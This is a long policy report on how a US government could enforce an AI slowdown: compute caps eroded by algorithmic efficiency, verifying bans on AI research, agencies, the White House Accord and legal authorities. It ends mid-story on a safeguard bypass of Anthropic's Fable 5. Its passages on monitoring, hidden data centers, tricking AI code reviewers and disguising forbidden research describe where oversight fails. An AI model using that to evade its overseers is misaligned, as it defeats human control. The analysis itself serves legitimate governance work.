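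Efficiency starts at 1 in some reference year. If it later reaches 3, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP produces as good a model as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have produced in the reference year. If efficiency grows by a factor of *a* every year, the same result after *t* years takes

compute needed = original compute / *a*ᵗ.

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a result that first took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁶ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later. A company that stayed just under a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP could by then train a model that would originally have needed nine times as much compute. An exemption for small models, such as the one at 10²⁵ FLOP in California's SB 27, would likewise cover increasingly capable models.

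According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while algorithmic efficiency has improved two- to sixfold a year. Together these make effective compute grow 10- to 30-fold a year. A ceiling on training runs stops the growth in physical compute but not in efficiency.

Better algorithms also make hidden data centers harder to find. A secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s and 45 megawatts. The table shows what the same result would take two years later, and how long it would take until 16 H100s were enough. The draft treaty that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would not monitor groups of chips that small.

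| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after two years | H100s for a 90-day run | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 8,000 | 11 |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 7 |
| 10× | 10²⁴ | 320 | 3.3 |
| 50× | 4 × 10²² | 13 | 1.9 |

Even if efficiency only triples each year, the secret site would need less than 10 megawatts after about 16 months, and satellites might then miss it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors must either keep increasing the amount of compute they monitor or monitor a large amount from the start.

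Companies and countries also keep adding chips during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that have both paused AI development, with one six months behind the other. The country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating on the first day, but less than six months if it waits two years.

### How fast efficiency is improving

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks stop measuring progress once models reach the top scores. There is also very little public data on the later stages of training, where companies now make many of their improvements.

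How long a limit can keep a particular capability out of reach depends on how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. One reason may be distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities and took 3 percent of the compute. Developers could still distill existing models during a slowdown that left those models in use.

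Past rates could overstate how fast a ceiling would erode, however, because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Part of the measured progress may therefore come from companies applying a few good ideas in ever larger runs, which a ceiling would prevent. But the experiments were far smaller than frontier training runs, and a ceiling wouldn't stop companies from improving their data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the gains.

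### How much AI speeds up research

If AI systems make researchers more productive, efficiency may improve faster. METR's November assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If efficiency alone improved twice as fast, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, because two years of progress would fit into one.

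The companies' own figures mostly measure effort or output. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. The agents did little high-level planning, and more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a staff poll, the median researcher guessed that AI had quadrupled their output.

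Public evidence of faster progress in algorithms is weaker. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracked seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including two contests to train small models quickly, and found no clear acceleration by August. But companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret, and Anthropic limits how much one of its public models will help with building frontier AI. A government that relied on published research to set its limits could therefore underestimate how fast algorithms are improving.

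### Changing the limits

A government could lower its compute limits every year to match gains in efficiency, but it would have to guess the rate. Suppose it divides a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP by three each year while efficiency actually improves tenfold. After two years, companies could reach results that would originally have taken 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 11 times the amount the government intended. If it instead divided the ceiling by ten each year while efficiency only tripled, the ceiling would be about 11 times too low after two years and would needlessly restrict many smaller developers. An agency that could see companies' training records would have a better estimate of the rate and could correct the schedule as it learned more.

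Rules based on what models can do don't require this guess. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed in August 2026 that the government identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. Companies that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers, safety research or defenses against misuse. Better algorithms would not weaken such a rule, and the rule would impose little burden if the dangerous capabilities never arrived.

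Those capabilities are hard to measure in time. As METR found with Anthropic's July models, even evaluators with unusual access may be unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. A test of a finished model may also come too late. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few, and that a company could probably never prove it had deleted every copy. A fairly low compute threshold would still help, because the government could use it to decide which projects to watch and test before training ends.

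The third option is to restrict some of the research that makes AI more capable or more efficient. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks governments would probably need to do this to restrain AI for more than a few months. This view assumes a halt that keeps dangerous models from ever being trained. A government that only wanted to delay such models by a year could allow more research.

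In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) suggests limiting improvements in how efficiently AI models run. In Tadepalli's model, AI progress can keep accelerating without more chips or staff only if each doubling of total research effort at least doubles this efficiency. The central estimate of the return on research is slightly above that threshold, so reducing the return by about 6 percent would prevent runaway acceleration. But the data are also consistent with a return less than half or more than twice as large, so 6 percent is too uncertain to be a responsible target. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments.

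### What makes research visible

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) studies how governments could verify a ban on some AI research, without taking a position on which research to ban. Scher assumes an international halt, but many of the same checks would work within one country.

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, but often only a few. About half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no method that could find every group of chips that small. But researchers usually have to test an idea at a much larger scale to learn whether it works in a frontier model, and larger tests are easier to detect.

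The number of people who can advance the frontier is also small, perhaps tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview many of them. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit the best ones into a secret program unnoticed. Criminal penalties would drive away researchers and investors. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the total effort to 1 to 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

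AI agents make detection harder because anyone with the weights can copy them, and some run on ordinary computers. But a government can monitor an AI agent's every action without most of the objections that monitoring a person this way would raise.

### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support a ban, in four groups:

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants |
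| Declared companies and researchers | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods, monitoring of what AI models are working on |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Better security for weights, algorithms and data |

Scher has most confidence in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect secret projects. Governments already know how to use both. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

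An AI system could review all of a declared company's code and report to inspectors only whether the code broke the rules. Inspectors would have to confirm that the company had submitted all of its code and that nobody had tricked or tampered with the system. Another AI system could monitor the work of the company's AI agents, although users might disguise forbidden research as something else.

Inspectors could also check large training runs for methods that nobody knew about when the ban began. A secret team might discover such a method on eight chips, but it would want a large data center to make full use of it. If inspectors monitored all the large data centers, the team could not do that without exposing its method.

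Governments could start using whistleblower channels, interviews, intelligence gathering and signed statements from employees fairly quickly, but most checks on chips need more research first. Inspectors can't yet reliably confirm which data a company used to train a model, or make chips run only approved models. A list of approved models would also have to exclude any that could do forbidden research, and no test can yet show that a model lacks an ability.

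Some of the 28 mechanisms may be undesirable even if they work, because, as Scher warns, a government could misuse them to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research. That risk seems greatest for sting operations and for software that records everything researchers do on their work computers, while whistleblower channels carry little risk of misuse. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening employees, although Scher thinks a weak signal could still prompt an investigation.

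### Unclear boundaries, scientific freedom and small teams

A ban on new algorithms needs a boundary that researchers can understand, and auditors already have trouble separating safety research from capability research. It would also miss improvements in data. Scher mentions possible limits on AI-generated training data, and a rule that computer code make up no more than 5 percent of a model's training data. A code limit that strict would probably ruin the model as a coding assistant, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

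Advance registration would let honest researchers learn whether a project was legal before starting it. Regulators could also ask whether a large training run used a new method, which is easier to answer than whether the method mainly improved safety. But a narrow ban might only move research elsewhere. When OpenAI restricted experiments on its Astra model in August, the computing used for Astra fell by 59 percent in a week. About 85 percent of the computing Astra lost went to experiments on other models.

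Restrictions would also intrude on scientific freedom, whatever limits the First Amendment sets. Researchers might avoid legal work that looked too close to the boundary, and inspectors could see unpublished ideas. Scher cites precedents, including a US law that treats nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment someone creates them. Those designs are a much narrower subject than general-purpose AI, whose methods are also useful in medicine and many other fields. A domestic slowdown could intrude less by covering only frontier companies and not universities. Academic discoveries would continue, but inspectors could stop the companies from using them in large training runs.

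The hardest objection to answer is that a few people with a few chips can make real progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* partly answers it by finding that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. That need for compute, the small number of experts and the threat of prosecution could together slow secret research considerably, at least while people do most of the work. If AI systems learn to do the research without people, a secret project will no longer need to recruit scientists who might talk, and interviews and whistleblowers will be much less useful. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so the government may have little more than a year to set up restrictions that depend on watching people.

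## What federal agencies do now and could do

The federal government has two main arrangements with frontier developers. One gives it early access to new models, and the other commits six large companies to outside audits. Both are voluntary, and neither limits how fast a company may develop AI. But they have put several agencies in contact with the companies, and the government would probably build on these arrangements if it decided to enforce a slowdown.

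### Early access to new models

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models the government most needs to examine. President Trump gave it this role on June 2, 2026, in *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The NSA's director sets a threshold on a classified test of hacking ability, and any model above it counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts. It can also let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners.

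The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines, and states that it does not authorize a licensing requirement. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The consulting firm EY says the administration shelved a previous draft after White House officials and industry worried about its effect on innovation.

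Even if the access period were compulsory, it would do little to slow development. It begins 30 days before a planned release, so a company could use a new model in its own research for months before the government saw it. The test also measures hacking, but the ability that matters most for a slowdown is doing AI research. Still, the law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order "builds significant institutional architecture", including the classified tests and the review period. A later rule could use both.

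Officials spent two months turning the order into a detailed framework. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that they discussed it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on August 4. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, but the administration does not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The public therefore doesn't know which models it covers or what the thresholds are. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system and asks whether companies may still share covered models with foreign governments. Companies have reason to treat the framework as more than a request, because in June the government used export controls to suspend two of Anthropic's models.

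The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, has its own testing agreements with developers, which are also voluntary. EY dates the latest to May 5. They cover Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document that the president calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

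1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that they don't hack into other systems;
2. have an internal team confirm that this monitoring works and fix any problems;
3. hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls;
4. have an independent committee of its board receive the reports.

In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that Trump described the accord as "morally binding" but that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's board. Trump told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misused AI, but none of those agencies is responsible for checking whether companies kept their commitments.

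The signers disagree about what comes next. The text mentions possible future laws or regulations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, the Trump adviser who opposes an approval process for AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers this form of self-regulation a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

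The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work, so a company could meet every December deadline before any audit took place. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report calling the accord "nonbinding", so a company that missed a date would mainly risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

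The task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, could recommend something stronger. It adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". Sacks chairs that council, so a recommendation for binding limits would be surprising.

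### Matching agencies to the work of a slowdown

A government enforcing a slowdown would have to test models, audit companies' use of compute, keep records of chips, look for hidden sites and punish false reports. Existing agencies have some of the skills, but Congress gave them their powers for other purposes. The table gives approximate figures for fiscal year 2024. The Trump administration has since reorganized much of the federal workforce, so the figures show the agencies' relative size better than their current strength.

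| Agency | Possible job in a slowdown | Main legal basis today | Budget, 2024 | Staff, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (then the AI Safety Institute) | Testing models, writing audit standards | General powers to develop standards, plus voluntary agreements | Up to $10 million | A few dozen |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Chip records, export licenses | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | $191 million | Under 600 |
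| Energy Department's nuclear security agency | Secure testing, inspection methods | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | $24 billion | About 2,000, plus tens of thousands of contractors |
| Intelligence agencies | Foreign programs, undeclared sites | National Security Act of 1947 | $76.5 billion | Secret |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | False public statements | Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 | $426 million | About 1,300 |

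The agencies with the most money spend very little of it on anything like AI inspection. CAISI has the most relevant expertise but by far the smallest budget.

### CAISI and the problem of deadlines

The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes making CAISI the government's center of expertise on AI. It recommends at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, and thinks managing a response to automated AI research would probably take much more. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has suggested $50 million to $100 million, so support for a larger CAISI is not limited to people who want a slowdown.

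IFP considers CAISI's position in government even more important than its size. Under its proposal, CAISI would report directly to a senior official in the White House or cabinet, place its own staff inside AI companies, and pay companies to do safety work, for instance by subsidizing compute for their alignment teams. It would also turn IFP's proposed risk thresholds into written guidelines before any sudden jump in capabilities. The guidelines would be nonbinding, but Congress or the president could use them if they decided to act quickly.

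A plan that OpenAI published in June would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a company could release it once a deadline passed, even if the evaluation was unfinished. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, concludes that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the people and tools to keep up.

A rough calculation shows how quickly CAISI could fall behind. Suppose six companies each release a model every two months, and each evaluation takes 12 specialists six weeks, or 72 weeks of one person's work. If each specialist works 45 weeks a year, CAISI needs

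36 evaluations × 72 / 45 ≈ 58 specialists.

That assumes the models are released at an even pace. If all six companies released models in the same month and CAISI had only 30 days to evaluate them, it would need about 100 specialists at once. The computing for 36 evaluations would also cost $14.4 million if each used $400,000 worth of tokens, as METR's Hugging Face inquiry did. That is more than the 2024 budget of CAISI's predecessor.

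The government could instead bar a company from releasing a model, or using it for research, until the evaluation is complete. Companies would then want CAISI to have enough staff, but officials could also delay a model indefinitely by leaving its evaluation unfinished. Khan notes that Anthropic's competing proposal would let the government block or reverse a release if a model failed its tests. That would give the tests more force, provided they are reliable, but Khan finds no agreed method for measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control.

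CAISI would also need to set standards for compute auditors. IFP recommends a consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, to develop verification equipment and coordinate building a data center that outsiders can fully verify. That work would address many of the technical gaps in monitoring declared chips. IFP also says companies should publish a breakdown of how they use their compute, but it opposes requiring this by law and prefers mandates that cover how companies manage risk.

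### Chip records, secure laboratories and intelligence

BIS could build a domestic chip registry by adapting the forms and databases it uses for export licenses. IFP wants the bureau to track sales of American chips, which would help locate hardware abroad. But BIS's records cover goods leaving the country, and its few hundred employees also control exports of machine tools, aircraft parts and many other products. Chips were smuggled under this system, as Nvidia's chief executive now acknowledges. A registry for a handful of American companies would be a smaller task than policing the world's chip trade, but BIS would still need more inspectors, as well as legal authority over chips that stay in the United States.

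BIS and CAISI both belong to the Commerce Department, which could make it easier to compare a company's chip deliveries with the compute its auditors report. IFP cites the department's expertise in chips and export controls as a reason to make it the lead agency on frontier AI. The June order instead gives the decision about covered models to the NSA, while the Commerce Department only advises on the process through its standards institute. Under a slowdown, someone would have to decide whether a company had broken a research limit, and two agencies using different tests might disagree.

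The Energy Department could handle work that is too sensitive for an ordinary office. Its nuclear weapons laboratories have classified computers, staff with security clearances, and experience testing AI models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. They have also spent decades developing seals, cameras and measurement techniques for nuclear inspections, and Los Alamos trains inspectors for the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their engineers could help design the trusted clusters and tamper-evident equipment that compute auditors need. They would have more to learn about frontier training, because logs of AI experiments are harder to interpret than uranium measurements.

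The department also has an interest in faster AI. It leads the Genesis Mission, a program launched in 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, and works with AI companies on the program. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. The laboratories could still supply methods and secure rooms without deciding whether a company had complied.

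Intelligence agencies can look for foreign projects that would not appear in any company's logs. IFP recommends that the NSA, CIA and FBI form a joint organization to study Chinese technology, sharing intercepted communications and reports from human sources. The organization's analysts would warn leaders when Chinese AI development posed an imminent risk or when a developer was ignoring its commitments. IFP also recommends that the agencies develop ways to monitor compute abroad without the host country's cooperation, and hire private AI specialists to help interpret what they collect.

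A law summarized in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) directs a Defense Department committee to study where AI is heading and what adversaries are doing, and to report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The report could give Congress a better estimate of the American lead, which determines how long a US-only slowdown could last.

Because the law restricts spying on Americans, the FBI would have to lead most searches for undeclared data centers inside the United States, usually with a court's approval. Sharing what the agencies learn is also difficult. Khan warns that using classified intelligence in model evaluations requires clearances and data-sharing arrangements that don't yet exist in usable form. An inspector told only to visit a building may not know what to look for.

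### The FTC and false statements

The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, which may include making false claims about safety. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. The investigations have not established that either company broke the law.

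The same approach could make voluntary compute disclosures more reliable. If a company announced that only 15 percent of its compute went to capability research, and its internal records showed 40 percent, the FTC could investigate the announcement as a deceptive statement. It would have a weaker case against a false report given confidentially to an auditor, because customers never saw it. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It also has few people who could reconstruct a training run from a job log, so it would depend on auditors or whistleblowers to find the discrepancy.

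Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump chose to lead the FTC in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force that set the accord's deadlines. His position could help the task force learn from the FTC's investigations, but it could also make companies less candid with the task force if they suspect the FTC will use what they say in a case.

### Government inspectors or private auditors

Private auditors will start first because of the December deadline, but nobody has said who qualifies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord requires auditors to be independent but doesn't define independence or the qualifications they need. An auditor might help design a company's controls and then approve them, or accept an assignment so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Another auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that proper rules would keep careless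 firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers' firms sell audits and would benefit from such rules, but the problem is real. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year.

Congress responded to that scandal by creating a board to register and inspect the auditors of public companies, and by barring auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. A licensing body for AI auditors could do the same, and also assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose. Private firms can hire quickly and pay competitive salaries, while the ordinary federal pay scale stops at about $200,000 a year, far less than many frontier researchers earn.

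Licensed auditors would still need a standard that the audited company didn't write. Khan points out that the annual audits in OpenAI's plan would test whether a company followed its own safety framework. A company with weak rules could pass. The White House Accord has a similar weakness, since its auditors will check controls that each company designs. For a research compute cap, the government would have to write one definition of capability research for every auditor to use.

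Government inspectors would have fewer commercial conflicts than private ones. Khan suggests that with roughly five frontier developers to inspect, a government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. As a precedent, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors full-time at nuclear power plants. It recovers most of its budget from fees that the industry must pay, so a plant can't stop paying an inspector who finds a problem.

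The main obstacle is recruitment. Putting a team of 20 at each of six companies would take 120 people, about two-thirds of the staff IFP wants for all of CAISI's work. AI systems could do some of the routine checking, but the government would still need people who could tell when those systems were wrong or when an engineer's explanation made no sense.

A new agency could combine testing, auditing and enforcement, and Congress could give it higher pay and its own funding, but setting it up would take time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and that year does not include the time lawmakers took to agree on its powers. An agency designed in 2027 might therefore not open until 2028, the year by which OpenAI hopes to have automated its research.

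The quickest workable arrangement is probably for licensed private firms to trace the job logs while CAISI writes the standards, chooses the firms, pays them from mandatory company fees and repeats a sample of their checks. CAISI could begin with a few dozen inspectors and add more as it learns which checks the firms are doing badly. If Congress later created a new agency, those inspectors could transfer to it.

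### Secrecy, borrowed expertise and favoritism

Some secrecy is necessary, because developers could train their models to pass a published test, and records of how a company trains its best model would help competitors and spies. But the framework is also unpublished, so the process is secret as well as the tests. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)) and 27 other groups, ranging from the progressive Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to release it, while accepting that some parts might have to stay confidential. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

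Secrecy would also complicate a slowdown, because a company is more likely to accept a limit if it can see that its rivals face the same one. The government could publish the limit, the definitions and each company's result while keeping the test questions and technical records private. Khan suggests that companies give a regulator the full version of any report they redact for the public, and that someone other than the company settle disputes over redactions. METR could have used such a procedure for its November assessment of Anthropic.

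The government's dependence on industry is harder to reduce. OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop its evaluation methods with the companies it evaluates. Khan accepts that this may be the quickest way to get access to models and technical talent, but notes that an agency free to revise its own standards is always open to influence from the companies that know most. Placing government staff inside the companies, as IFP proposes, would teach them a great deal, though some might hope to be hired there later. Rotating inspectors between companies, restricting the jobs they can take afterward and paying outside researchers to check the methods would limit the companies' influence. Public consultation before CAISI changed a binding standard would also help, but it would make changes slower.

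The opposite danger is that officials use the rules against a company they dislike. Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", and the models the government suspended in June were Anthropic's. Security concerns may have justified the suspension, but a company can hardly show that officials applied a threshold unfairly if the threshold is secret. One of IFP's criteria for any policy is that it avoids a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused. Even under a uniform cap on research compute, officials would decide which companies the cap covered and which research was exempt, so both decisions should come with written reasons and a right of appeal.

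## What existing law lets the government order

To compel a slowdown, federal agencies would need legal authority to give orders to companies that refused to cooperate. Congress has passed no statute for limiting AI training, so the president would have to adapt older laws on defense supplies, exports and foreign emergencies. Those laws could supply parts of a licensing system, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey written while President Biden's 2023 AI order was in force, concludes that a full system would almost certainly need new legislation.

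| Law | Compel reports | Inspect | Stop a release | Stop a training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Yes, used for AI in 2024 | Text covers premises; untested at AI companies | Possibly, by controlling services; untested | Possibly, by controlling chips; untested |
| Export Control Reform Act | Yes, about exports | Yes, to enforce export rules | For foreign users; used in June 2026, legality disputed | Not directly |
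| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Yes, about dealings with a foreign link | Mainly records | For foreign users, but with an exemption for information | Only with a foreign link; untested |

### Compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) dates from 1950, when the Truman administration needed steel and other supplies for the Korean War. Section 705 lets the president demand records, reports and sworn testimony from any company, and inspect its premises, when this helps to carry out the Act. The government has mostly used the section to survey industries that supply the military.

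Biden's order applied it to AI. Developers planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to report on the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any above 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. The Commerce Department began demanding reports in January 2024, and BIS later proposed a rule to collect them every quarter. BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

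Critics argued that the DPA exists to increase production, not to restrict it. The Institute for Law & AI finds this objection legally dubious, and a demand for information doesn't by itself restrict anything. But nobody sued, so no court ruled on the objection. The reporting duty was also unusual because it had no end date, whereas earlier surveys described an industry at a single point in time. A compute disclosure every two weeks would be even more demanding.

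A new order could probably make companies give officials their compute figures, but the government would have a harder time publishing them. Section 705 protects confidential information unless the president finds that keeping it secret would harm national defense. The section's maximum fine is $10,000, which is small for companies this rich. At $2 per chip-hour, that is the cost of running 30,000 chips for ten minutes. General sentencing law allows larger fines, and executives would probably take the possible year in prison more seriously.

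### Priority orders and control of chips

The best-established DPA power lets the government require a company to fill "rated" government orders before its other orders. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that officials regularly use this power to buy defense supplies, including software.

The government could slow research this way by buying the chips' time. Take a company with 500,000 chips that spends 64 percent of them on capability research. To bring that down to 15 percent, the government would have to occupy 245,000 chips:

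245,000 chips × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $4.3 billion a year.

The government would need a real use for the chips, such as safety testing or defending computer networks. The cost would also be high compared with what Congress has recently provided for the DPA. According to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), the administration is spending a $1 billion fund on pipelines, power lines and coal plants. That whole fund would pay for the use of one company's chips for less than three months.

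A broader clause lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as needed for national defense. The Commerce Department's regulations describe several kinds of allocation order. One limits how much of a resource a company may use for a given purpose, which is close to a cap on research compute. Another can require a company to stop making something or to use its facilities differently. On their face, these rules come closer than any other existing law to allowing a domestic slowdown.

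The Defense Production Act's allocation powers were written for shortages. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs could not otherwise be met without serious disruption. Advanced chips may well be scarce, but a cap on them would be meant to prevent dangerous research, not to supply the military. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a citizenship question on the census because the official reason for it was contrived. A claim that the Pentagon needed the chips could fail for the same reason if the Pentagon left them idle.

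The government used allocation to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to keep masks and other medical supplies in the country in 2020, but has rarely used it otherwise. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic supply its models without restrictions on their use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause might favor the government in a dispute over contract terms, but is much less sure that the government could use it to force a company to retrain a model. An order not to train a model would also go well beyond established practice.

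### Whether Congress renewed the Act

Most of the DPA was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap spending law moved the date to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed that law on September 2 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). In early December the Act was therefore still in force, but most of it would expire within days unless Congress extended it again.

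Congress usually renews the Act, though sometimes late. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. It also lists lapses from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. A slowdown based on the DPA could therefore end by accident if a federal budget dispute delayed renewal. Section 705 provides that its power to demand information continues for two years after the Act ends, but the expiry clause also covers section 705, so a company could contest any demand made during a lapse. The section on voluntary agreements between companies, which includes an antitrust defense, is one of the few that never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

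A longer renewal could come with narrower powers. A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031. Under the bill, the president could use priority powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would also limit control of a material's distribution in the civilian market to one year, plus up to 180 days (US House of Representatives, 2026). A president could declare an emergency over AI easily enough, but the time limit would rule out a long slowdown under this power.

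### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS require a license before anyone sends controlled goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Under BIS's regulations, showing certain technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". BIS can demand records, issue subpoenas and inspect goods to enforce these rules, and a willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison. An auditor backed by this law would have much stronger penalties available than one backed by the DPA, but only for questions connected to exports.

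BIS can also act quickly. It usually controls a technology by adding it to a public list, but it can instead notify a single company by letter that a particular export now needs a license. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, without public comment, and BIS has used them to restrict Nvidia's sales to China.

Export rules generally don't cover software that its developer has published without restrictions. Once anyone can download a model's weights, BIS has little power over who uses them. An export rule would therefore restrict companies that keep their weights secret more than those that publish them.

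### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic gave the government an early look at its newest models before releasing Fable 5 to the public in June. Fable 5 was a version of the more restricted Mythos 5 with added safeguards against misuse, particularly hacking. Within days, officials heard that someone had found a way around the safeguards.

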